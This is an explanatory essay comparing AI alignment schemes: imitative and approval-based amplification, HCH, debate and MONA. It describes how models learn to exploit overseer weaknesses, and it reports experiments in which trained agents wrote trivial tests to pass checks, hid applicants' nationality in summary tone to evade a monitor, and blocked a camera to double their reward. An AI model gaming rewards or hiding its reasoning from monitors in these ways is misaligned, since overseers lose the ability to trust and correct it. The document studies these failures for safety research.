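According to Dai, Christiano's main worry was that once the overseer became more capable than the model, getting as close as possible to HCH would not give good results without a sophisticated definition of "close". Saunders thought approval was easier to test with people because the trees were smaller and experts who knew the whole tree were available, as in Ought's reading-comprehension experiments. Saunders still leaned towards using imitation wherever possible and approval for tasks where approval was much easier.

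Dai also reported that Saunders, and presumably Christiano, thought approval-based amplification could be safe, but Dai did not really understand why, and Saunders had not yet given the others a fuller argument. The emails contain good reasons to expect trouble with imitation, but much weaker reasons for confidence in approval. The end point of approval-based amplification is also harder to describe than HCH.

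In a separate discussion, Dai asked what would stop a reward-trained model from finding answers that exploit the overseer's weaknesses. Christiano replied that developers would have to fix those weaknesses anyway. A competitive system needs to search many possible actions for the highest-rated one, and amplification strengthens whatever searching H already does. If imitation and reward training both need an overseer who is hard to fool, avoiding reward saves little work.

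Dai thought an overseer who runs a search can fit it to the situation, by deciding how many candidates to test and which ones are too risky to generate. In reinforcement learning, the developer has to choose such limits in advance and apply them to every question. Dai's argument is a good reason to prefer imitation if overseers can learn to search safely, but Saunders's point that nobody had worked out a safe limited search counts against relying on it.

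Christiano expected to combine imitation and training by reward eventually. Developers have done so with language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading models as agents trained by reward, with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive starting model.

### Repairing imitation

If the overseer is too good to copy, it could simplify its answers. Dai compared this to a teacher simplifying a subject for a child. The overseer could make the demonstrations gradually harder, make them easier again when M stops learning, and then try a different way of improving them. In the tunnel example, Amp(M) would write down a range even though it knew the exact figure. Dai got no reply to this suggestion in the emails. Elsewhere Christiano warned that finding a method within the learner's abilities can be much harder than doing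 the task, because the demonstrator has to understand what the learner can and can't do.

A better measure of distance would also get the robot to stack the blocks. The measures above treat a slow stack as completely different from a quick one. The Wasserstein distance instead takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest total distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a quick stack is 1 away from a slow one, and either is 10 away from a collapse. Always toppling the blocks is then 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 away from the person's behaviour. Stacking slowly every time is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 away, and stacking slowly 95 per cent of the time and toppling the blocks otherwise is only 0.95 away. The best imitator now stacks the blocks, although it still copies the person's failures.

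Somebody has to decide how bad each error is, which is easy for blocks and hard for answers to open questions. A rater has to decide what matters in an answer before judging that "between 200 and 400 million" is closer to "312 million" than "150 million" is. Christiano suggests that a rater could score how well M's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, but M would then be maximising a score again. A developer could also infer the person's goal from the demonstrations and train the robot to pursue it. But if the person always builds perfect towers quickly, the demonstrations don't show whether a tower built slowly is better than one that is too short.

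Another criticism is that imitation gives all training examples equal weight, including the unimportant ones. Hubinger replies that developers can choose the most informative questions as they go or give important examples more weight, and that a perfect copy will still be the best possible model. This makes imitation more efficient, but it doesn't help a model that can't copy the overseer. If the developer discards every demonstration in which the person topples the pile, the robot still can't copy the quick stacks that remain.

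### Meeting halfway

Christiano's most developed fix, described in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* on Arbital, makes the demonstrator adapt to the learner. It is a game with three players: Hugh, the human overseer; Arthur, the AI learning the task; and Eva, another AI that tries to tell Hugh's work from Arthur's.

In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who produced which result. Eva gets +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur gets the opposite. Arthur doesn't need information about the task's purpose, because it is rewarded only for making Eva mistake it for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task, but he tries to do so in a way that makes Eva mistake him for Arthur. The scheme assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure.

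Suppose the task is to stack the blocks, and Hugh begins by stacking them in 3 seconds. Eva learns that quick stacks come from Hugh. Arthur can't stack that fast, so it loses every round whether it stacks slowly or topples the pile, and it can't learn from its payoffs which is better. Hugh then studies how Eva is guessing and slows down to 10 seconds. Eva can no longer identify Hugh by speed, but a collapsed pile must be Arthur's because Hugh always completes the task. Arthur now loses if it topples the pile, but if it stacks the blocks slowly, Eva can only guess at random and Arthur earns zero on average. The game settles with both stacking the blocks in 10 seconds.

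Without Hugh's adjustment, this is close to an older method, in which a classifier learns to recognise the expert and the learner trains to fool it. Christiano describes how that method can fail in a video game. Hugh sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human, so Arthur spends its time chasing stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score in other ways. In the new scheme, Hugh stops collecting stars, Eva retrains to find another difference, and the process repeats. Eva has to train against all of Arthur's past strategies, because if it responded only to the latest one, the two could keep cycling through the same strategies.

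Arthur can learn a task this way only if Hugh and Arthur can both do it by methods that Eva can't tell apart. Christiano calls this the intersection of their abilities, and it can be much weaker than either Hugh or Arthur. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving. Hugh would therefore need help from AI assistants, as in amplification, to widen the range of methods he can demonstrate.

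The scheme is appealing because it does not train Arthur to produce results in the world. Hugh decides how to do the task, and Arthur's reward depends only on Eva's guess. A catastrophic action would also give Arthur away if Eva could recognise its consequences, because Hugh would be very unlikely to take it.

Once Arthur is in use, most of its actions take effect without a check. Occasionally the system pauses before Arthur's action takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing what Arthur chose, asks Eva how it will judge, and chooses his own action. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which one is Arthur's. Arthur chooses every action as if this check were going to happen.

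Christiano lists several difficulties. Hugh has to understand Eva's judgements well enough to adapt to them, so Eva must explain them or give detailed feedback. Eva and Arthur also have to stay roughly equal in strength, as earlier work on training one model to fool another shows.

The scheme also depends on what Eva can detect. Christiano uses the example of an AI that has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. To recognise this from the picture alone, Eva might have to compare it with every picture ever made. Eva might therefore miss it, and Arthur would do as well by copying as by drawing. Showing Eva how Arthur made the picture would expose the copying, but it would also reveal that the picture was Arthur's. In approval training, the overseer can look at how M reached its answer because the overseer already knows that the answer is M's.

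## What would each method produce if training were perfect?

The robot toppled its blocks because it couldn't copy the person closely enough. Even if a model had no such limits and training reached the best possible score on every question, imitation and approval would still lead to different models. Hubinger argues that people can work out roughly what perfect imitation would produce, but have little idea what perfect approval training would produce.

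### A test for training objectives

A loss function measures how badly a model does, and training searches for a model with low loss. Hubinger calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model with the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want. Such a model can still make honest mistakes. One that behaved like a tree of careful people would sometimes be wrong about tunnels, and Hubinger would still count it as aligned. A loss function fails the test if one model with the lowest possible loss is helpful and another is dishonest, because both get the same score.

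The word "outer" distinguishes this from inner alignment, the problem of whether training produces a model that pursues the objective. Hubinger's test assumes that training succeeds.

No real training run reaches a perfect score, but Hubinger argues that the best scorers still matter because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops tracking a goal once people optimize hard for it. An overseer's ratings might rise with the quality of the answers while M is weak, then stop tracking quality once M can find answers that only look good. If a loss function passes the test, its score still tracks the goal at the very top, so Hubinger expects the link to hold up better as training methods improve. Hubinger also thinks that work on objectives keeps its value. For example, researchers still train models to classify photographs correctly, but they soon replaced the simple early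 network designs.

The block-stacking robot shows a gap in this argument, because a loss function can have a good optimum and still reward a model that falls short of it for behaving badly. Hubinger accepts that training can go wrong before it reaches the optimum, for instance if M learns to deceive its trainers.

Readers of Hubinger's essay on the test also questioned the definition. For any model with a perfect score, one can imagine a second model that gives the same answers, and so also scores perfectly, but first hacks the computer it runs on. No loss function would then pass the test. Hubinger replied that a model's outputs should include every way it can affect the outside world. Memorisation is also a problem, because a model can score perfectly on a finite list of training questions by storing the answers, and its score then doesn't show how it would handle a new question. Hubinger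 therefore describes the limit of imitation assuming unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to the whole approach of trying to capture what people want in a loss function, training an AI on it and getting the AI to care about nothing else. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he thinks each step adds either a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, a loss function could fail Hubinger's test and still be useful for training a good model.

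### Three rounds of each method

Suppose H asks two subquestions about every question, and both methods start with H working alone. Mₙ is the model after round n.

| Model | Perfect imitation | Perfect approval training |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | Writes what H would write alone | Writes the answer that H alone would rate highest |
| M₂ | Writes what H would write after consulting M₁ | Writes the answer that H would rate highest after consulting M₁ |
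| M₃ | Writes what H would write after consulting M₂ | Writes the answer that H would rate highest after consulting M₂ |

Under imitation, M₃ again behaves like a tree of people, here with seven members, and more rounds bring the tree closer to HCH.

Under approval training, M₃ gives the answer that H, helped by two copies of M₂, would rate highest. Each copy of M₂ gives the answer that another H, helped by two copies of M₁, would rate highest. Each copy of M₁ gives the answer that an H with no help would rate highest. The tree still contains seven people, but it also contains seven models, one above each person, and each model maximises the approval of the person below it. Christiano defined the same structure in 2016 and called it max-HCH.

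This limit can differ from the answer that HCH would rate highest. Suppose M answers that the largest risk to the tram line is the contractor's hidden debts. H doesn't know whether this is true and asks a helper to check the accounts. In HCH the helper is a person who reads the accounts, or asks other people to read parts of them, and might report that they look normal. In the approval tree the helper is a model that gives the reply an H with less help would rate highest. If that H finds a detailed story about concealed loans more convincing than "the accounts look normal", the helper tells that story. H then rates the original answer highly, and M learns to write it.

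A developer who wanted the answer that HCH rates highest could train a model by imitation until it approximated HCH, and then train a second model on the first model's approval. Only the second model would be trained on approval. Hubinger mentions this as a separate scheme, since approval-based amplification trains the helpers on approval too.

### Which limit can people reason about?

Hubinger argues that developers can analyse a tree of people because they choose the people and can control what those people do. They can study how a person handles one question and then reason about how the answers combine. The approval tree contains many models, each trained to get approval from a different judge with different helpers. Hubinger thinks it would be very hard to guarantee anything about such a tree, especially as people already game each other's approval in ordinary life.

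This argument shows only that the approval tree is hard to analyse, not that it is dangerous. There is also a step-by-step argument for the approval tree. If H alone rates answers to easy questions correctly, M₁ will answer easy questions well. With M₁'s help, H can then rate answers to harder questions correctly, so M₂ will answer those well, and so on. But at every step, H must rate answers correctly even though the model has, in effect, considered every possible answer, including any that would mislead H.

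Hubinger makes the same complaint about debate. Irving and colleagues argue that debate with optimal play could answer any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with limited memory, even if it needs a very long time. They model the judge as a reliable procedure. To trust what perfect training would produce with a human judge, developers would have to understand how superhuman debaters would behave when a person judges whatever text they produce. Hubinger suspects that false claims can be easier to defend than true ones, for example because they offer fewer points to attack.

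Optimal debaters might not discuss the question at all. According to *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, a judge who cares about consequences will approve of many things besides a correct answer. For instance, a debater could stop arguing about the tram line and warn the judge about a fire hazard in the judge's home. The essay gives more than 99 per cent confidence that this is a problem for optimal play with such judges, but only 70 per cent that there is no easy fix and that the problem matters in practice. The same problem affects other systems that aim at human approval, including the approval tree.

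### Is a tree of people safe?

The tree of people is easier to reason about only if the people in it behave in ways that are easy to reason about. Saunders warned that they might search for the best-rated answer, which would make the tree a search for approval too. Saunders therefore thought imitation was as likely as reward to end up exploiting a flaw in the overseer.

Hubinger would tell the people not to do such things, especially not to use the tree to run arbitrary computer programs. Saunders replied that the difference between the two methods then depends entirely on those instructions, which may also make the system less capable. Developers could limit approval training too, for example by automatically discarding any answer outside a class they know to be safe.

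People in the tree might run programs without meaning to if each of them sees only a short message. Saunders has explained that a designer might set this limit because some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might corrupt whoever reads them. The first victim could then pass the input on to the rest of the tree, and short messages leave less room for such an attack. But somebody who sees only a few words at a time can't think through a hard problem, so the tree may be able to solve one only by working like a computer, with each person carrying out one small step. Hubinger doubts that a tree limited in this way could do much, and thinks people need to see more.

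Saunders also warned against assuming that HCH would be safe just because its members mean well. In one example, a worker named Bob splits up questions. An expert team led by Alice could replace Bob with a table of 100 million possible questions, each with its subquestions and code to combine the answers. The team could also keep Bob and have him follow a detailed manual. In both cases the system's safety comes mainly from the team's design, and the team would use Bob because the full table would be too long to write down. Saunders thought HCH would need this kind of design work to stay safe as it grew, so knowing that HCH consists of people isn't enough to judge its safety without also knowing what is in the manual.

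Another objection, raised by a reader of Hubinger's essay, is that large groups can make decisions that no single intelligent person would, as human society often does. In the tree, this could happen through competition between messages. Somebody near the bottom might ignore the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is alarming enough, each person above passes it on. If one in a million people did this in a ten-level tree of 1.1 billion, there would be about 1,100 such messages, and the most persuasive would travel furthest. None of this requires bad intentions. Hubinger hopes that control over the people can rule out this kind of selection, but nobody knows how strong the selection would be in a tree of that size.

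HCH may also have more than one possible form. Its definition requires only that each answer be what Hugh would say after consulting HCH. If Hugh passes a question on unchanged and repeats the reply, the definition holds whether everybody says "yes" or everybody says "no". A reader of Christiano's essay suggested a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH has several solutions if questions don't get smaller as they are passed down, and said that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

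This matters for Hubinger's test, because every model that scores perfectly has to pass. Suppose the developer trains M to match the answers H gives after consulting the current M, and H always consults it. A model that always gave the universal answer would score perfectly, since H would read the answer and repeat it. The three-round scheme above avoids this because each model copies H working with an older, fixed model, and the four people at the bottom have nobody to consult.

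### Safe at what level of ability?

Another commenter asked Hubinger whether telling HCH's members to answer only simple arithmetic questions would make it aligned. Such a tree would be harmless but useless, so the claim that HCH is aligned means little unless it also specifies a level of ability. Hubinger agreed and restated his claim to say that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be unaligned.

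Christiano noted a similar trade-off in 2016, that a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. Christiano guessed that max-HCH could match the ability of its underlying learning algorithm and that the imitation version probably could not, but didn't know whether either would stay faithful to the person's judgement. Hubinger adds that HCH would fall short if hard problems need flashes of insight that people can't reproduce by splitting up questions.

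In theory the tree can be very powerful. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* concerns an idealised version of amplification in which H is an efficient procedure and M is perfect. An earlier result showed that both imitative and approval-based amplification could reach every problem in PSPACE. The new proof extends this, for the basic form of HCH, to EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. In the proof, the tree tracks a computer program step by step until the program halts. This is a problem for Hubinger's defence, because a tree whose members may not run arbitrary programs can't use this method freely. The proof therefore gives little reason to think that a safely instructed tree would be powerful.

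Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader version of this complaint in a 2018 critique of Christiano's approach, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works", and he thought Christiano's answers to individual objections made other difficulties worse. HCH fits this pattern, since banning search makes the tree safer but weaker, and allowing it makes the tree more capable but less safe. Hubinger still has a reason to prefer imitation, because a developer can at least choose how much search to allow. But the claim that imitation's limit is safe holds only for trees whose ability nobody has measured.

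### Rating closeness to the overseer's own answer

Hubinger notes that approval training could also have HCH as its limit if H rates M's answers only by how close they are to an answer H has already chosen, and the helpers learn in the same way. M would then score highest by giving H's own answer. Unlike ordinary imitation, this method gives partial credit for answers close to H's, so a sensible range for the tunnel's overrun could earn a decent score.

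The match with HCH isn't exact if H's answers vary. For example, the overseer of the tram plan usually names steel prices as the main risk. If M's answer earns a reward of 1 for matching the overseer's and 0 otherwise, M earns the most reward by writing "steel prices" every time. The overseer would ordinarily rate this slightly lower than a faithful imitator's answers, because the imitator sometimes mentions the ground. In the limit, training with this reward produces a tree in which every copy of H always gives their most common answer.

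Hubinger has a more serious doubt. H still reads M's answer before scoring it, and reading it may change how H thinks about the comparison. Suppose H's note says "steel prices", and M writes a long argument that the unsurveyed ground will drive up the amount of steel. H may decide that the note meant this all along. Closeness ratings lack the protection of a counterfactual oracle, a proposed question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer before the outcome is known.

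M could still earn a maximum score by misleading H. It couldn't score higher that way than by copying H's answer exactly, but Hubinger's test requires every model with a perfect score to be trying to help. If M couldn't work out H's answer, it might even score higher by misleading H than by giving an honest near miss. A program could compare the answers instead, so M would have no person to mislead, but someone would have to define closeness for open questions, which was already a difficulty for imitation.

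## How can a model learn to fool its overseer, and what can be done about it?

In a comment on the essay that Saunders wrote as William_S, Dai described how reward training could teach M to exploit the overseer's weaknesses. If training goes on long enough, M will sample a bad answer that Amp(M) rates highly. Updates then make that answer more likely, until M gives it most of the time. Researchers call this reward hacking, since M raises its reward by exploiting the overseer's errors instead of doing the task better.

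Suppose that on each attempt at the tram question, M has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing a named engineer who warns that the tunnel will flood. The warning is so detailed that Amp(M) scores it 1.0, while every other answer scores 0.6. The probability that the warning appears at least once in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. In 50,000 attempts it is over 0.99.

With a baseline of 0.6 and a step size of 1, each appearance raises the warning's logit by about 0.4, which multiplies its odds by about 1.5. The first appearance takes 10,000 attempts on average, the second another 6,700 and the third another 4,500. After about 25 appearances, M gives the invented warning half the time. Because the waits keep shrinking, this takes only about 30,000 attempts.

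M can learn to fool its overseer without intending to. Dai pointed out in another discussion that a model might be thinking about something unrelated to its overseer in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the rating. Training then reinforces that line of thought because it scores well. An overseer who searched M's reasoning for a plan to deceive would not find one.

### Does copying avoid the problem?

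Imitation has the same problem, as Saunders warned, if the overseer searches for the top-rated answer. Suppose H answers each question by asking copies of M for ten answers and choosing the one that scores highest. H then writes the invented warning with probability 0.001, and M learns to do the same. In the next round H chooses from ten answers by the new M, and the probability rises to 0.01. It rises to 0.095 in the third round and 0.63 in the fourth. Four rounds of choosing the best of ten are equivalent to one search through 10,000 answers, unless H and the copies get better at spotting the invention between rounds.

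Christiano therefore thought that developers must make the overseer robust whichever method they use. Even so, an imitator has less incentive to exploit the flaw. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organisation FAR AI, rates alignment methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the system that helps train it. The article gives imitative amplification a high ability, a low incentive and a medium overall risk. Debate and recursive reward modelling get a medium ability, a high incentive and a high overall risk. These ratings are the authors' judgements, but the difference in incentive follows from the training signal, because only reward training rewards M for a high score.

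### Staying close to an imitator

Dai suggested replacing maximisation with quantilisation. A quantiliser takes the answers an imitating model would give, keeps the best-rated 1 per cent and picks one of those at random. This makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as before, so the invented warning rises from 0.01 per cent of answers to 1 per cent. The limit holds only if the imitating model stays fixed. If the developer trains a new model on the quantiliser's answers and again keeps the top 1 per cent, every answer kept will contain the invented warning.

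The same cap applies to good answers. If the imitator would propose a brilliant route for the tunnel once in a million attempts, the quantiliser will propose it at most once in 10,000. Dai recognised this drawback, and asked how cautious a developer would have to be and how to measure the loss in ability.

The KL penalty has a similar effect. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has strength β, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely. This cap is 100 when β is about 0.22. The invented warning scores only 0.4 higher than the other answers, so at that setting it becomes about six times as likely, and M gives it 0.06 per cent of the time. M gives it 23 per cent of the time when β is 0.05, and almost 100 per cent of the time when β is 0.02.

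A developer could instead set a fixed limit on the KL divergence between M and the imitator. This gives less protection against rare bad answers, because the divergence is an average over everything M writes. A limit of 1 would let the frequency of the invented warning rise to about 15 per cent.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that the distance from a starting policy has no direct connection with how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They add that the developer has to choose how strict the limit should be, which is difficult if nobody can tell when reward hacking is happening, and that choosing the 1 per cent in quantilisation is difficult for the same reason. Hubinger considers a related scheme in which M earns reward but may not stray more than a fixed distance from HCH. Its safety would depend on how distance is measured and on whether a slightly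 altered HCH is still safe.

### Checking harder as training goes on

Saunders hoped that Amp(M) could spend more effort on each new answer as the number of answers grows. Suppose Amp(M) starts by accepting a bad answer once in 100,000 attempts, so the expected number of mistakes in the first 10,000 attempts is 0.1. If the error rate never changes, the expected number reaches 1 after 100,000 attempts and keeps growing. But if Amp(M) works hard enough to cut its error rate to a quarter every time the total number of attempts doubles, the next 10,000 attempts add 0.025 expected mistakes, the 20,000 after that add 0.0125, and the expected total never exceeds 0.15.

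This works only if some finite amount of effort is enough to expose each misleading answer. That seems plausible for the invented engineer, since somebody can look the name up. It is less plausible for an argument that gets more persuasive the longer a person thinks about it. Saunders also suggested that Amp(M) could reject many probably good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He said nobody had yet shown that either idea works.

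### Building a robust overseer from fragile ones

Christiano thought that limits such as a KL constraint were tricky but might help. He put most of his hope in security amplification, which aims to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. In *Universality and security amplification*, he defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person they are supposed to help. A large group can outvote a member who turns uncooperative at random on one day in a million, but a clever argument that reliably corrupts one person will also corrupt every copy of that person.

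The group does this by splitting every question until each member sees only a very simple piece. Suppose the simplest message that can corrupt a person has a complexity of 50, on some scale, and the group can split any question into pieces with a complexity below 50. Then no member sees a message that could corrupt them. An attack on the group as a whole would have to be more complex than 50, and a group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

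Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a person generating questions at random would be to come up with it. The complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability of generating Q. Half the time, the person generates a question by first thinking of a bigger one and then picking one of its subquestions. A subquestion is simpler than its parent if many parents could have led to it. For example, somebody might ask when an event happened because they want to know whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as no single parent accounts for more than 1/32 of the ways to arrive at it, so each split has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original question.

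The scheme also depends on simple questions being safe, which people could test. Christiano calculates that ten people who each generated a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year. He expects a deliberate search to find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so it seems feasible to check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, and doesn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. Saunders estimates that these numbers correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. An overseer who can see only this much at a time has low bandwidth, while one who can spend an afternoon reading has high bandwidth.

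A low-bandwidth overseer loses some abilities. Someone fluent in French may be unable to explain how they translate a sentence, so they can't split the task into pieces. If no member of the group is allowed to read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the overseer may know no French and can only suggest looking in a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and proposes that the system learn to use outside sources such as human translators. He leaves open whether enough of these weakened overseers could still solve arbitrarily hard problems together.

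A group can fail to cooperate with the user even if every member does. For example, one member might ask what the user wants, get a description of the user's values, and then ask which action is best according to that description. Both questions are innocent, but the group is now optimising for a description that may be wrong. Dai similarly worried that splitting up tasks is like programming, and that the people who do it will make mistakes. Christiano agreed that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that come from the human, and that the process of training M can add others.

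### When the model knows more than the overseer

An overseer without these weaknesses can still give a bad answer a high score if it lacks information. Christiano's example is an AI that defends a computer system. H can see every bit the AI sends over the network, but a harmless-looking sequence of bits might cause a lot of trouble. The AI may have learned this from the vast amount of network traffic it saw in training. Christiano calls the problem of finding out everything an agent knows about its proposed action informed oversight.

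Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that this is probably an important part of intelligent behaviour in people too. An overseer who rejected all such actions would lose their benefits. Amplification might eventually explain them, but by then M would be proposing more sophisticated actions that nobody could explain. There is also no clear line between actions people understand and those they don't, since every action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

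M could earn extra reward for explaining its action well. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders points out that this can fail when a good explanation would lower the overseer's rating of the action. Suppose an informative explanation earns up to 0.2. A sound action with a full explanation earns 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A harmful action that looks excellent earns 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 with a full explanation, but 0.9 without one. M therefore earns the most by taking the harmful action and not explaining it. A larger bonus would change the result, but Amp(M) can tell how much an explanation leaves out only if it already knows what M knows.

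Christiano's ideal is an overseer that knows everything the agent knows. If Amp(M) rates action a₁ above a₂ after taking all of the agent's knowledge into account, people should trust that rating over their own opinion and the agent's. The agent then has no private knowledge to exploit and earns the highest reward by choosing what really looks best.

Hubinger describes a way to train towards this. The developer trains an agent, π, by reinforcement learning in some environment, and trains the question-answerer M alongside it. M learns to imitate Amp(M) as usual, and also to give H the information needed to predict what π will do and how the environment will respond. Amp(M) then uses this information to check π for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, and π loses reward when the check finds any. At the end the developer discards π and uses only M, which should have learned whatever π learned.

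Training two models takes more compute, and predicting π might be very hard. A capable and deceptive π could also do damage before the developer discards it, for example by choosing actions to influence M's training. The scheme therefore depends on Amp(M) learning to understand π before π learns to evade Amp(M). It gives M an incentive to share what it has learned about π, but M's own knowledge still needs checking by the same means as before.

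### Rewarding one step at a time

Approval-based amplification scores each answer separately, so M gains nothing by using one answer to set up a higher score for the next. An agent that acts over many steps is usually trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives each action credit for all the rewards that come after it. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied agents that get credit only for the current step's reward. They call the method MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation ignores later rewards, but the overseer rewards actions that seem likely to be useful later.

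Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 0.1 for correct tests, plus the share of the tests that the program passes. If it writes thorough tests, the program passes 70 per cent of them, for a total of 0.8. If it writes the same trivial test ten times, the program passes them all, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with these totals, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 either way, so training does not favor trivial tests.

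Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action and the reward for it, but not later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, so MONA does nothing to prevent the invented engineer's warning, which needs only one answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such single-step hacks are often easier to detect, provided that developers keep each step small enough to judge. Their follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, adds that training a chatbot on people's ratings of single responses is already short-sighted in much the same way.

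They compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the programming setting, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompted to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. Another model checked that the agent's tests were correct but ignored how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called the standard sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less of the reward they trained on but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

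In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. The team built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Agents with ordinary training scored above 0.4 without setting off the monitor, because they learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones. When the researchers switched only the applicant's nationality, these agents did much worse. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the switch did not affect them.

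The researchers had accidentally run one version with the penalty reversed, so mentioning nationality earned extra reward. The agent with ordinary training still hid it in the tone of the summary. They suspect earlier safety training had taught the model not to mention nationality, and that conveying it through tone was easier to learn. If so, a developer can end up with hidden reasoning without training against a monitor.

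The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both and get twice the reward. Agents that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended, while those that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. An agent that began training with the cheating strategy unlearned it under MONA. This is evidence that MONA changes which strategy is rewarded, because an agent that started without the strategy might have avoided cheating only because it never tried it.

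In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents never settled on collusion under either method, so this setting gave no comparison between the two.

### What one-step approval costs

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, the researchers rated each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model made decisions from it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the fixed copy responded to that signal. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out.

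This is a problem for amplification, where copies of M help H look ahead. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who rates loan summaries by consulting a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high. Copies of M could pass on a hack in the same way if H asked them only how well an action would turn out. H would have to ask for their reasons, which brings back the knowledge gap.

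An overseer who approves only what seems useful will also reject good ideas that nobody understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move. MONA can still do better than imitation. They prove that if the approval for each action equals the result an expert would get by continuing from there, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak and too rarely in charge of anything important to justify the loss in performance.

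In the grid setting, a developer can trade some safety for ability by letting the agent look a few steps ahead. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the job well, but it still succeeded without cheating over some range of look-ahead. That range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. A developer facing an unknown hack wouldn't know how many steps it takes, so they would have to guess how far ahead is safe.

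These grid experiments computed the approval from a perfect solution to the task, sometimes with random noise added. Real overseers have no such solution. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect solution with two small classifiers. One was trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The agent's reward was the difference between the two predictions. The first two rows of the table come from the original team's published data.

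| Training method | Cheated | Did the job as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA, approval from a perfect solution | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA, approval from classifiers (best run) | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The last agent didn't cheat, but it seldom did anything useful either. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it anything. With more training, the agent might learn to do the job or to block the camera. Runs of about a million steps with the same classifiers would show which.

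## How can debate and amplification be combined?

Debate is another defence against the invented engineer who warned that the tunnel would flood. If Bob is rewarded for finding fault with Alice's answer, he has a reason to check whether the engineer exists. Amplification can help the judge, who otherwise has to weigh the two arguments alone. The two methods are easy to combine because they share most of their structure, as Irving and colleagues showed by comparing them part by part.

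### Matching the parts

In Amp(M), H both chooses the subquestions and combines the answers. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suppose the developer also trains models to do these jobs. Amplification then has three modules. The Answerer turns a question into an answer, the Questioner turns a question into subquestions, and the Checker turns the question, the subquestions and their answers into a final answer. Debate also has three modules: Alice, Bob and the judge.

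| Job | In amplification | In debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | The Answerer copies the answers that H reaches with help | Alice learns by winning |
| Find the point to examine next | The Questioner copies the subquestions that people ask | Bob learns by beating Alice |
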